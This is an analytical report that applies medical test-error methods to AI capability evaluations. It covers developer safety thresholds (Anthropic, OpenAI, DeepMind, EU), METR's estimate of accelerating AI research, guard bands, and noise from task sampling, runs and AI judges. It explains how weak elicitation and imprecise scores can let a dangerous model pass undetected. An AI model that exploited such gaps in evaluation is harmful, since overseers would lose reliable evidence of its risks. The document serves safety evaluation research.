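That conclusion may be stricter than the survey answers justify. The survey's title refers to risk among patients "soon after discharge", while sensitivity is measured among patients who go on to have a cardiac event. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with chest pain will have an event, and doctors correctly discharge 600 of the others. If they also discharge six of the 100, about 1% of discharged patients will have an event, but the sensitivity is only 94%. A sensitivity of 99% would mean missing one patient, a risk of about 0.2% after discharge. Survey questions therefore need to specify which group of patients the percentage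 refers to.

Another survey approached the question less directly. Clinicians in six countries read about a patient with diabetes at a follow-up visit and said how large a change in HbA1c would lead them to alter the treatment. Loh and colleagues explain how the researchers turned the answers into limits on imprecision, using the formula for the smallest change that measurement error and ordinary biological fluctuation are unlikely to produce:

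smallest significant change = √2 × z × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV_A is the imprecision of the test, CV_I is the natural fluctuation within one person, and z depends on the level of confidence. The √2 accounts for variation in both results. If clinicians act only on large changes, the test can be fairly imprecise.

At 80% confidence, the median answers from the six countries allowed an imprecision of 3.5% to 11% when HbA1c was rising, and 7.4% to 25% when it was falling. A rise suggests that the patient is getting worse, so clinicians respond to smaller rises than falls. Loh and colleagues also suggest that clinicians may have learned to give falls little weight, because an unusually high result tends to be followed by one closer to the average even if nothing has changed.

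At 95% confidence, some countries' answers produced no limit. The survey assumed that HbA1c fluctuates by 4% within one person. With that figure and a z of 1.96, even a perfect test could not reliably detect a change smaller than about 11%. If the fluctuation is 1.2%, Loh and colleagues' figure for healthy people, a perfect test could detect a change of about 3%.

### The conflicting limits for HbA1c

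One review extracted HbA1c specifications from 18 papers. Eight of them used model 1b, and three of those eight gave no numerical limit. The table lists limits from the studies and guidelines that gave numbers, all as percentages on the haemoglobin scale.

| Basis for the limit | Largest imprecision |
|---|---|
| Reliably detecting a change of 0.5 between two results | 2% |
| Decision limits in guidelines, for monitoring | 1.6% |
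| Decision limits in guidelines, for diagnosis | 2.6% |
| Most statistical and simulation studies | 2–5% |
| Six-country survey, 95% confidence | up to 9% |
| Six-country survey, 80% confidence, falling HbA1c | up to 25% |

Much of the disagreement comes from different views on how large a change must be to matter. With a starting value of 7% and a natural fluctuation of 1.2%, detecting a change of 0.5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires an imprecision of no more than 2.3%, while detecting a change of 1.0 percentage point allows up to 5%. A limit of 9% would suit clinicians who disregard changes smaller than about a quarter of the result.

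The survey is closer to what doctors do, but the statistical studies are closer to the evidence on patients, since some base the important change on treatment trials. Doctors also learn what to ignore from the tests they have, so Loh and colleagues warn that the survey answers may reflect the error doctors were used to. A specification based on such a survey could end up justifying the imprecision of existing tests.

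The scale can make the limits look more different than they are. Rotgers and coauthors, who derived the limits from guidelines, give 2.6% for diagnosis on the haemoglobin scale but 4.3% in the newer units. The two scales have different zero points, so the same error is a different percentage on each. A rise from 6.5% to 7% on the haemoglobin scale is about 8% of the starting value, whereas the corresponding rise from 48 to 53 in the newer units is about 10%.

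The purpose of the test can make a larger difference. For beta-hydroxybutyrate, a substance that accumulates in a dangerous complication of diabetes, Kilpatrick and coauthors found that an unbiased test could have an imprecision of 21.5% and still distinguish four diagnostic categories. To detect a fall of 0.5 mmol/L from a level of 3, the imprecision could be no more than 9% at 90% confidence, 7% at 95% and 5% at 99%.

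### Who decides what is acceptable?

The main objection to model 1b is that it depends on a value judgement. For example, some published specifications for HbA1c set a desirable uncertainty of 3% and a minimum standard of 3.7%. One study linked these to diabetes misclassification rates of 2% and 3.7% respectively, but no simulation can show that a 3.7% misclassification rate is tolerable. Other simulations of the same test give different rates, so the choice of study also affects the answer.

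Decision analysts can at least make the judgement explicit through net benefit. This counts the true cases that a test finds and subtracts the false alarms, after weighting them by how much less a false alarm matters:

net benefit = true positives − false positives/R

where R is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one missed case. The next table applies this to the invented populations of Smith and colleagues, with a cut-off of 40 and 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. The calculations and the values of R are illustrative.

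| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Net benefit, R = 20 | Net benefit, R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 98% | 98% | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| Imprecision of 20% | 91% | 89% | 85.9 | 89.7 |
| Bias of +5 | 99% | 84% | 92.2 | 98.0 |
| Bias of −5 | 93% | 99.9% | 93.3 | 93.3 |

All four tests meet the minimum sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 80%, but the imprecise one has a much lower net benefit than the others. When a missed case is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the test that reads 5 units too high is slightly better than the perfect one. Its bias has the same effect as lowering the cut-off, which was too high given how much worse a missed case is. Lowering the cut-off deliberately would be better than keeping the bias, which is less visible and may drift.

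The judgement is more credible if people make it before they see the results. A target product profile states what a new test must achieve, and is written before anyone develops the test. The UK medicines regulator published one for rapid Covid-19 tests after seeking consensus among manufacturers, health professionals and regulators. It set a desirable sensitivity of 95% and an acceptable minimum of 80%, with a desirable specificity of 99% and an acceptable minimum of 95%. Lord and coauthors proposed a five-step method for setting such minimums by weighing a test's benefits against its harms. Critics can still object that the numbers come from expert opinion, and that people often choose 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% out of statistical habit.

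Hyohdoh and coauthors analysed 65 million laboratory results from 99,000 patients to find the values at which doctors ordered repeat tests or started medication. This method uses what doctors did instead of what a few experts say they would do, but it reflects current practice, including any mistakes that doctors regularly make.

### Errors near the limit and errors far from it

A simple misclassification rate counts every wrong decision equally. But missing a diabetes diagnosis probably does less harm in a patient with a true HbA1c of 6.6%, just over the limit, than in one at 7.2%, who is more likely to benefit from treatment. Loh and colleagues likewise suggest that mistakes within 0.3 of the limit may be more common but less serious than mistakes further away.

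One response is to grade errors by severity. Researchers developed an early version, the error grid, for home glucose meters in the 1980s. They plotted each meter reading against a laboratory result and divided the plot into zones, from A for clinically accurate readings to E for errors that could lead to dangerous failures of treatment. An AI laboratory could grade misclassifications as minor, moderate or major, and set the strictest limit for the major ones.

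Grading makes bias look worse relative to scatter. The following figures are calculated, assuming an HbA1c test with an imprecision of 3%.

| True HbA1c | Chance of a result below 6.5%, no bias | Chance of a result below 6.5%, bias of −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 31% | 94% |
| 7.2% | 0.06% | 8% |

Scatter alone almost never causes the more serious mistake, but a moderate bias causes it in one patient in 12. A laboratory that counted only total mistakes could miss this increase among the many minor ones.

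Laboratories can also report a grey zone around the limit and repeat the test if a result falls inside it. Australia already requires a second high HbA1c result before a doctor diagnoses diabetes. Loh and colleagues say a simulation should follow the actual procedure as closely as possible. A second test can catch a false positive caused by scatter, but bias will probably affect both results.

The whole procedure can matter more than the precision of any single test. An abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020* (2021), from the team behind the 2019 review, describes a simulation of a stool test that helps doctors diagnose inflammatory bowel disease. When doctors relied on a single test with a cut-off of 50 micrograms per gram, the results were highly sensitive to upward bias. A procedure with a cut-off of 100 and a repeat test was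 largely robust to greater measurement error. The two procedures differed in both cut-off and number of tests, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from repeating the test.

Most simulations leave out doctors' judgment. Doctors consider symptoms and other tests, and they usually give a borderline result less weight than a very abnormal one. Simulations that treat every result as an automatic decision therefore probably overstate the harm from measurement error. Testing this would require clinical audits or other studies of patient outcomes, and few exist.

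### Lessons for AI evaluations

None of these medical studies concerns the capabilities of AI models, so the lessons here are inferences, and the numbers are again invented.

The three steps transfer well to AI evaluations, with a change to the first. An AI developer is deciding about one model rather than a population, so it should fix several possible true scores near the threshold and simulate each separately. It can then report the chance of a missed crossing at each true score. Smith and colleagues note that fixed values are useful for studying what happens close to a cut-off, but can't support conclusions about a whole population.

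An AI developer also needs to adapt the error model. Medical laboratories often state imprecision as a percentage of the true value, whereas the developer should calculate it from the assumed true score and the number of tasks. Smith and colleagues allow for separate sources of error, so the simulation can include separate terms for the choice of tasks and differences between runs, along with a range of possible biases from weak elicitation.

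Cole's finding about bias should apply even more strongly to AI, because only underestimates cause missed crossings. Suppose an evaluation has a downward bias of 4 points and an imprecision of 4 points, and every true score near the threshold is equally likely. Cutting the bias to 3 points would reduce missed crossings by about 19%, whereas cutting the imprecision to 3 points would reduce them by only about 5% and would require nearly twice as many tasks.

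The troponin result depended on few heart-attack patients having levels near the threshold. A developer can't be sure that its next model will score far from the threshold, so the result doesn't mean that AI scores can also be imprecise. A developer can still copy the low threshold, which has the same effect as a wide guard band.

Unlike the rule for diabetes, the rule for repeat testing here should require two low scores before a developer goes without safeguards. Requiring two high scores before adding safeguards would reduce false alarms but miss more crossings. For a model 5 points above the threshold and an unbiased evaluation with an imprecision of 5 points, one score would miss the crossing 16% of the time, while two independent scores would both miss it 2.5% of the time. But a model 5 points below the threshold would trigger safeguards 29% of the time instead of 16%. If both evaluations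 had a downward bias of 5 points, the chance of missing the crossing would rise to 25%, so the second evaluation should use different tasks and preferably a different elicitation team.

Severity grades are useful for AI if harm rises gradually above the threshold. Scatter rarely shifts a score by 20 points in an evaluation with hundreds of tasks, so a developer who wants to prevent the worst mistakes should look first for large biases.

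Surveys could help set the acceptable miss rate, but developers should not be the only respondents. Emergency physicians have a professional duty to the patients they might wrongly send home, whereas AI developers have a commercial interest in setting the rate high. A target product profile for a capability evaluation could draw on regulators and outside experts as well as developers. All three groups should agree on the profile before seeing how precise current evaluations are, because the HbA1c survey suggests that people may come to accept the error they are used to.

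Finally, an AI developer may lack the safeguard that doctors provide. If its policy permits release below a score of 50, staff may treat 49 and 20 alike, and the simulation would describe the decision quite accurately. If staff also weigh other evidence, commercial pressure could lead them to find reasons to dismiss a high score more readily than a low one, and a realistic simulation would include that tendency.

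## How AI developers and regulators use evaluation scores near thresholds

Published safety policies rarely contain simple rules like those in the examples so far, such as adding safeguards at a score of 50. AI companies mostly describe their thresholds in words, and senior staff decide from several kinds of evidence whether a model has reached them. The main exception is an Anthropic threshold that refers to a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In 2026, estimates of that pace were so close to double that measurement error could determine which side of the threshold they fell on.

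### What the policies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) matches capability thresholds with protections. One threshold covers models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher one covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. Neither threshold is defined by a test score. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The company's experts draft a risk assessment, other staff comment on it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

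In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could overlook new risks or be stricter than necessary. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That amounts to a minimum for the gap d, but the policy doesn't give a number.

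The consequences of crossing a threshold are also less automatic than in the invented examples. Under Anthropic's current policy, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research counts as "highly capable", and the company must get an outside review of its risk report if it has removed important information from the public version. It commits to delaying development only in certain situations, for instance if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. A false alarm would therefore usually harm the company less than a cancelled release would, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence.

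OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in words. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, and Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High models, and also during development for Critical ones. Reaching a preset performance level on OpenAI's automated tests indicates only that a model may have reached a threshold, and experts then investigate further. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described this framework as "the foundation" of its approach to severe risks, and published a separate document on how its practices fit new Californian and European rules.

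Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) in words. Testers run early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold set low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels for machine-learning research as "CCL not reached". A reader can't tell from that label whether the model was far below either level or just short of it.

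The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring a guard band. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers and include a safety margin, whose width they choose, when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for weak elicitation during the assessment, which biases the score, for capability gains after the assessment, and for safeguards that might fail, which is unrelated to the score. A single margin could cover all three, but a company would need to estimate each one to know whether the margin was wide enough.

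| Policy | Numerical cut-off | Acceptable error rate | Required precision | Buffer or margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only for automated AI research | None | None | None fixed; dropped a sixfold buffer in 2024 |
| OpenAI | None for the capability levels themselves | None | None | None fixed |
| Google DeepMind | None for the capability levels; alert thresholds on individual tests | None | None | Alert threshold set below the critical level |
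| EU Code of Practice | Left to each company | None | None | Safety margin required, width not given |

No developer or regulator appears to have published a performance specification for a capability evaluation.

### Buffers measured in compute and months

Developers test models at intervals, so a model could cross a threshold between one test and the next. A buffer guards against this by having the developer act while the model is still far enough below the threshold that it should not reach it before the next test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes buffers measured in months or in effective compute, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a company triples its training compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

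Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If the company tested after every fourfold increase, the buffer would exceed the interval between tests by a factor of 1.5.

A developer can apply such a buffer to a score only if it knows how quickly the score rises with effective compute. If the threshold is 50 and the score rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, a sixfold increase would add about 16 points, so the developer should act at 34. If the score rises by 30 points instead, the buffer is about 23 points and the developer should act at 27. Neither figure allows for measurement error. With a 100-task suite, a guard band of about 8 points would lower the first figure from 34 to 26.

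Looking back on its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions and it relied on rough ones. The company thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. It then dropped the buffer from the policy, explaining that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to determine how large one should be.

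The same review found that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic believed the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low, but a buffer of uncertain size may not be large enough to make up for weak elicitation.

The pace of progress also affects how long a buffer lasts. In a footnote to the current policy, Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which effective compute grows ninefold, and explains that double the pace would mean growth of about 81-fold. At the baseline pace, a sixfold buffer lasts nearly 10 months. At double the pace it lasts less than five. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, so a buffer that once covered the longest interval with months to spare would no longer cover it. (The company also analyses significantly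 more capable models between reports, which reduces the problem.)

A buffer set in months always covers that many months, but the number of points it represents depends on the pace of progress. Six months of growth would be threefold at the baseline pace and ninefold at double the pace. If the score rises 20 points with every tenfold increase, the developer would need to act 10 points below the threshold in the first case and 19 points below it in the second. A company that kept its old trigger score after the pace doubled would have a buffer of three months instead of six.

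### A threshold with a number

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It is also met if AI capabilities improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main measurement, which is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate is just below the threshold of 2, and the interval extends well to either side of it.

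If the true ratio is equally likely to be above or below 1.9, and the upper half of the uncertainty follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies about a 40% chance that the true ratio exceeds 2. To reduce that chance to 5% without changing the estimate, METR would need to cut the standard error from about 20% to 3%, which would take roughly 40 times as much independent data. Adding benchmark tasks wouldn't be enough, because the trend is a line through a limited number of models, each of which adds only one point.

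The estimate also depended on which models were included. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9. That increase is twice the remaining distance to the threshold. METR concluded more broadly that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a wider interval of about 1.3 to 3.

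The threshold's definition may also introduce bias. Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The fastest of several noisy estimates will usually be too high. If three earlier periods had the same true pace, and each estimate had a standard error of 10%, the highest estimate would be about 8% too high on average. A true doubling would then look like an increase to about 1.84 times the earlier pace, so Anthropic could miss that the threshold had been crossed. This is an inference from the definition's wording, and the company may correct for the bias.

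Anthropic had already had a borderline result in the summer. Its public risk report for August stated that the pace had not yet doubled, though SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. The private version expressed more doubt, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It put Anthropic's central estimate just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the indicators implied a ratio of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

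A ratio of 1.97 is below 2, but only a very precise measurement could show that the true ratio is also below 2. If Anthropic's estimate were as uncertain as METR's later one, the chance that the threshold had been crossed would be about 47%, or somewhat lower if Anthropic was right that its figure was probably too high. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

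In November, Anthropic changed its position. Zinner reports that the company announced in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

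The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Faster progress shows up in benchmark trends only after the research behind it is done, so a company that waited for a clear trend would act late. Acting on a forecast provides a buffer of time, but the decision then depends on the error in the forecast as well as in the scores. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models the company means, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

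Outsiders can't easily check the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would report on where it stands against its policy.

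### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

OpenAI has twice acted before it was sure that a model had crossed a cybersecurity threshold. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. OpenAI based this on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI formally designated the model Critical in September.

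Applying safeguards when a developer "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold is guarded acceptance in everyday language, since doubt counts in favour of safeguards. But the phrase doesn't specify how wide the guard band is, or how large a chance of missing a crossing the developer will accept.

The table uses Anthropic's threshold of 2 to show how much this matters. It assumes that an estimate of the pace has the same relative upward uncertainty as METR's estimate of 1.9. The figures are calculated from METR's interval, and neither company uses this rule.

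| Largest acceptable chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 | Highest estimate at which the developer could rule out a crossing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 |
| 20% | 1.69 |
| 10% | 1.55 |
| 5% | 1.44 |
| 1% | 1.26 |

A developer who accepted a 20% chance that the model had crossed the threshold would start taking precautions at an estimate of about 1.7, while one who accepted only a 1% chance would start below 1.3. Both could truthfully say that they could not rule out a crossing. An estimate of 1.9 would trigger precautions in every row except the first.

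By that standard, Anthropic could not have ruled out in August that the threshold had been crossed. Both the private report and METR described exceeding 2 as plausible, but Anthropic concluded publicly that the pace had not doubled. OpenAI treated its doubt about Astra as a reason for precaution, whereas Anthropic reported its best estimate and added that it was uncertain. This difference in wording could lead to different decisions even if the two companies had identical evidence.

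Anthropic has used a more cautious default elsewhere. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than it wanted. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This commitment creates a guard band that outsiders can at least partly check, because they can compare a new model with Opus 4.5.

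If a developer doesn't state how wide a band of scores around the threshold it treats as uncertain, it can also narrow that band without anyone noticing. A company under pressure to release a model could raise the chance it accepts of missing a threshold crossing from 5% to 20%, and still say that it had ruled out the capability. A company might also exaggerate its doubts if a cautious announcement made its product sound impressive.

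A developer's past decisions could give some indication of how wide its guard band is. If the band is wide, many models that the developer flags as a precaution should later turn out to be below the threshold. A developer whose precautionary flags are nearly all confirmed by later testing is probably waiting until it is almost certain before flagging a model. OpenAI confirmed its suspicion about Astra within a month, but one case is compatible with almost any width.

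### When no single score decides

The most serious objection to a precision requirement is that, contrary to what this arithmetic assumes, a score usually doesn't play a large part in the decision. Most thresholds describe what a person could do with a model in the real world, and no test measures that directly. Staff therefore combine automated tests with expert opinion, trials with human participants and comparisons with earlier models. A precise score on one narrow test could mislead them by seeming more authoritative than messier evidence that is more relevant to the danger.

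In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1, the level at which it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which it could replace rare experts. The company reached the same conclusions for Claude Opus 5.5. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for Mythos 5.1, most of the case that the model falls short of CB-2 rests on exercises in which people tried to get dangerous help from it. In these exercises, the model failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or technical advice with well-judged confidence. Doubling the number of questions in an automated test would do little to show whether a model has strategic judgement.

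A precise measurement of AI research can still mislead. According to The Indian Express, METR asked Anthropic employees how much more productive AI made them, and users of the most capable internal model answered about 12 times on average. The measured pace of progress had risen only 1.9 times. The two figures are compatible because, as Anthropic points out, doubling researchers' output need not double progress. But surveying thousands more employees would make the figure of 12 more precise, not closer to the quantity in the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February report, also cites evidence that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

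People sometimes disagree about what a threshold means. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had revised the definition in July to exclude cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress is constant or slowing, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Metrologists call the doubt left by an insufficiently detailed definition "definitional uncertainty", and more data can't reduce it. If a threshold could reasonably be read as either 1.8 or 2.2, measuring the pace of progress to within 0.01 is of little use.

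These are good reasons not to base the decision on one precise score. Precision still matters, though, because individual tests carry weight, especially those that developers use to rule a capability out. If a model can't complete a task that any successful attacker would have to complete, the developer can reasonably conclude that it isn't dangerous in that way. That conclusion doesn't hold if the model failed only because of bad luck or weak elicitation.

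An analyst can calculate how reliable such a test must be when combined with other evidence. Suppose the other evidence leaves a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and the test correctly clears 80% of models that haven't. If the test misses 5% of models that have crossed, a clear result lowers the chance to about 1.5%. If it misses 30%, the chance falls only to nearly 9%. A developer who considers a missed crossing 20 times as bad as a false alarm should add safeguards when the chance of a crossing exceeds 4.8%, so a clear result would justify going without them only if it came from the first test.

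In this example, a result showing no crossing would be enough as long as the test missed no more than 16% of crossings. If the other evidence had left the chance of a crossing at 50%, the test could miss no more than 4%. Holistic judgement therefore changes how precise the test must be, and can relax the requirement considerably, but doesn't remove it.

Exercises with human experts have measurement error too, even when nobody reports a score. Suppose 10 experts, chosen at random from a larger group, try to obtain dangerous help from a model and all fail. That result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 26% in the larger group. If 30 experts all fail, the figure falls to about 10%. A developer using the 10-expert exercise to rule out a capability would have to decide whether 26% was low enough, just as it would with an automated test.

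Several kinds of evidence together provide less reassurance than they seem to if they share a weakness, such as the same poor elicitation. Comparisons with earlier models can also carry errors forward. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the research threshold, noting that its research abilities were comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. An unnoticed error in the earlier assessment of Mythos 5 would therefore also affect the judgement about Opus 5.

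## How precise AI capability scores are today

Developers rarely state how precise their capability scores are, but researchers have measured the noise in many AI evaluations. A score on a suite of about 100 tasks can shift by 4 or 5 percentage points depending on which tasks happen to be included. Changing the scoring rules or the software around the model has shifted some results much further.

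### Tasks, runs and graders

Random error in a score comes from the choice of tasks and from differences in the model's answers between runs. If a person or another AI model grades the answers, the choice of grader adds more.

For the first two sources, the starting point is Miller's division of the variance into a part from tasks and a part from runs. If a model attempts each of n tasks K times, then

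variance of the score = (between-task variance + within-task variance/K)/n

Between-task variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs from one task to another. Within-task variance measures how much its results vary over repeated attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. The standard error σ is the square root of the whole expression. Adding tasks (raising n) shrinks both terms, but repeating each task more times (raising K) shrinks only the second, so extra repeats can't make up for having too few tasks.

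Two sets of questions can have the same average score but differ in how much results vary between repeated attempts at a question and between questions. NIST gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. A group of language models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about logical fallacies. The models answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their performance varied more between table questions. Rerunning the test would therefore improve the precision of the fallacy score more than that of the table score.

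Repeating each task can reduce variance even less on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If it solved each of the inconsistent tasks half the time, the between-task variance would be 1/6 and the within-task variance 1/12. Repeats could then remove at most a third of the total variance, compared with two-thirds in Miller's worked example.

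The table applies the formula to a model with this mix of results.

| Tasks | Runs per task | σ if the score stands for a wider set of tasks (points) | σ if only these tasks matter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | unlimited | 4.1 | 0 |
| 200 | 3 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 600 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

METR launches six runs per task. With 100 tasks, going from one run per task to six would reduce σ from 5.0 to 4.2 points, whereas using the same 600 runs on 600 different tasks would reduce it to 2.0.

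The last column gives the error in benchmark accuracy, which leaves out between-task variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates benchmark accuracy with a driving-theory test whose questions are public, where the aim is to learn that specific set. A safeguard score should measure generalized accuracy, so the larger figures apply.

Miller also suggests a way to remove the within-task part without reruns. If a model answers a multiple-choice question in a single token, testers can use the probability it gives to the correct answer instead of sampling an answer. This doesn't work when the model has to reason or use tools first, which rules it out for most evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

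### Comparing two models is easier

Much of the research on evaluation noise is about whether one model is better than another, which even very large tests cannot always show. *evalci* reanalyses a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not statistically significant. The reanalysis was deliberately conservative because it had only each model's total score, not its result on each question.

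An evaluator who has the results for each question can compare two models question by question, which removes much of the random variation that comes from the choice of questions. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a test of 164 coding problems. If an evaluator treats the two scores separately, a difference must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing the results and averaging repeated runs lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

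Wang finds that in paired comparisons, inconsistency between runs usually contributes more error than the choice of questions, so averaging over repeated runs helps a lot. That advice doesn't apply to a safeguard threshold. A threshold of 50% is a fixed number with no results on individual questions to pair with the model's answers, so the full between-task variance remains.

A developer could cancel much of the task-sampling error by defining the threshold as a reference model's performance on the same tasks, but would then have to be confident about how dangerous the reference model was.

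### AI graders add error that more tasks don't remove

Many evaluations use another AI model as a judge. If the judge is slightly too strict, it is too strict on every task, so adding tasks doesn't reduce the error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much error evaluators miss when they ignore the choice of judge and the wording of prompts. In its examples on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones.

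Collecting more data can make a confidence interval less likely to contain the value it is meant to estimate. Messing used records from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and had AI judges score the same answers. The target value was the average over three judges and five prompts. With one judge and one prompt, 95% confidence intervals contained the target about as often as they should at 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time at 2,000, because the intervals narrowed around a single judge's scores.

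On the AILuminate safety benchmark, differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. Using three judges and three prompts on the same 141 responses cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of the original design. Using five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. When Messing analysed MMLU, which has an answer key and so needs no judge, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 3%.

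Judges can account for most of the variance in a final score even when they aren't the largest source of variation in individual ratings. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that ratings on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, varied most between scenarios. Those differences average out over many scenarios, but the judges' consistent leanings don't. At the default settings, these leanings accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark score.

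Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that more questions improve precision more than a better judge would. The two findings apply to different measurements. Kaplan measured how much a model's behaviour changed after further training, using the same judge before and after. Any constant bias in the judge cancels out of that comparison but remains in a score that a developer compares with a fixed threshold.

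Safeguard evaluators could copy a check from Kaplan's study. He compared two independent samples from the same unchanged model. The measured difference should be zero, so any difference that appears shows how much of a result could be noise.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four small language models 876 harmful prompts, using 20 combinations of random seed and sampling temperature. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different labels in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the majority label 92.5% of the time across all temperatures, ranging from 98.7% at temperature zero to 90.3% at the highest temperature.

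An error rate of 7.5% matters much less for an average than for a single prompt. If the disagreements were independent, they would give the average over 876 prompts a standard error of less than 1 point. Changing the judge had a larger effect. One judge classed 83.1% of Llama's responses as refusals, and another classed 79.3%. Larsen measured willingness to help rather than ability and tested small models, so these figures illustrate the sources of error but don't estimate their size in a frontier capability test.

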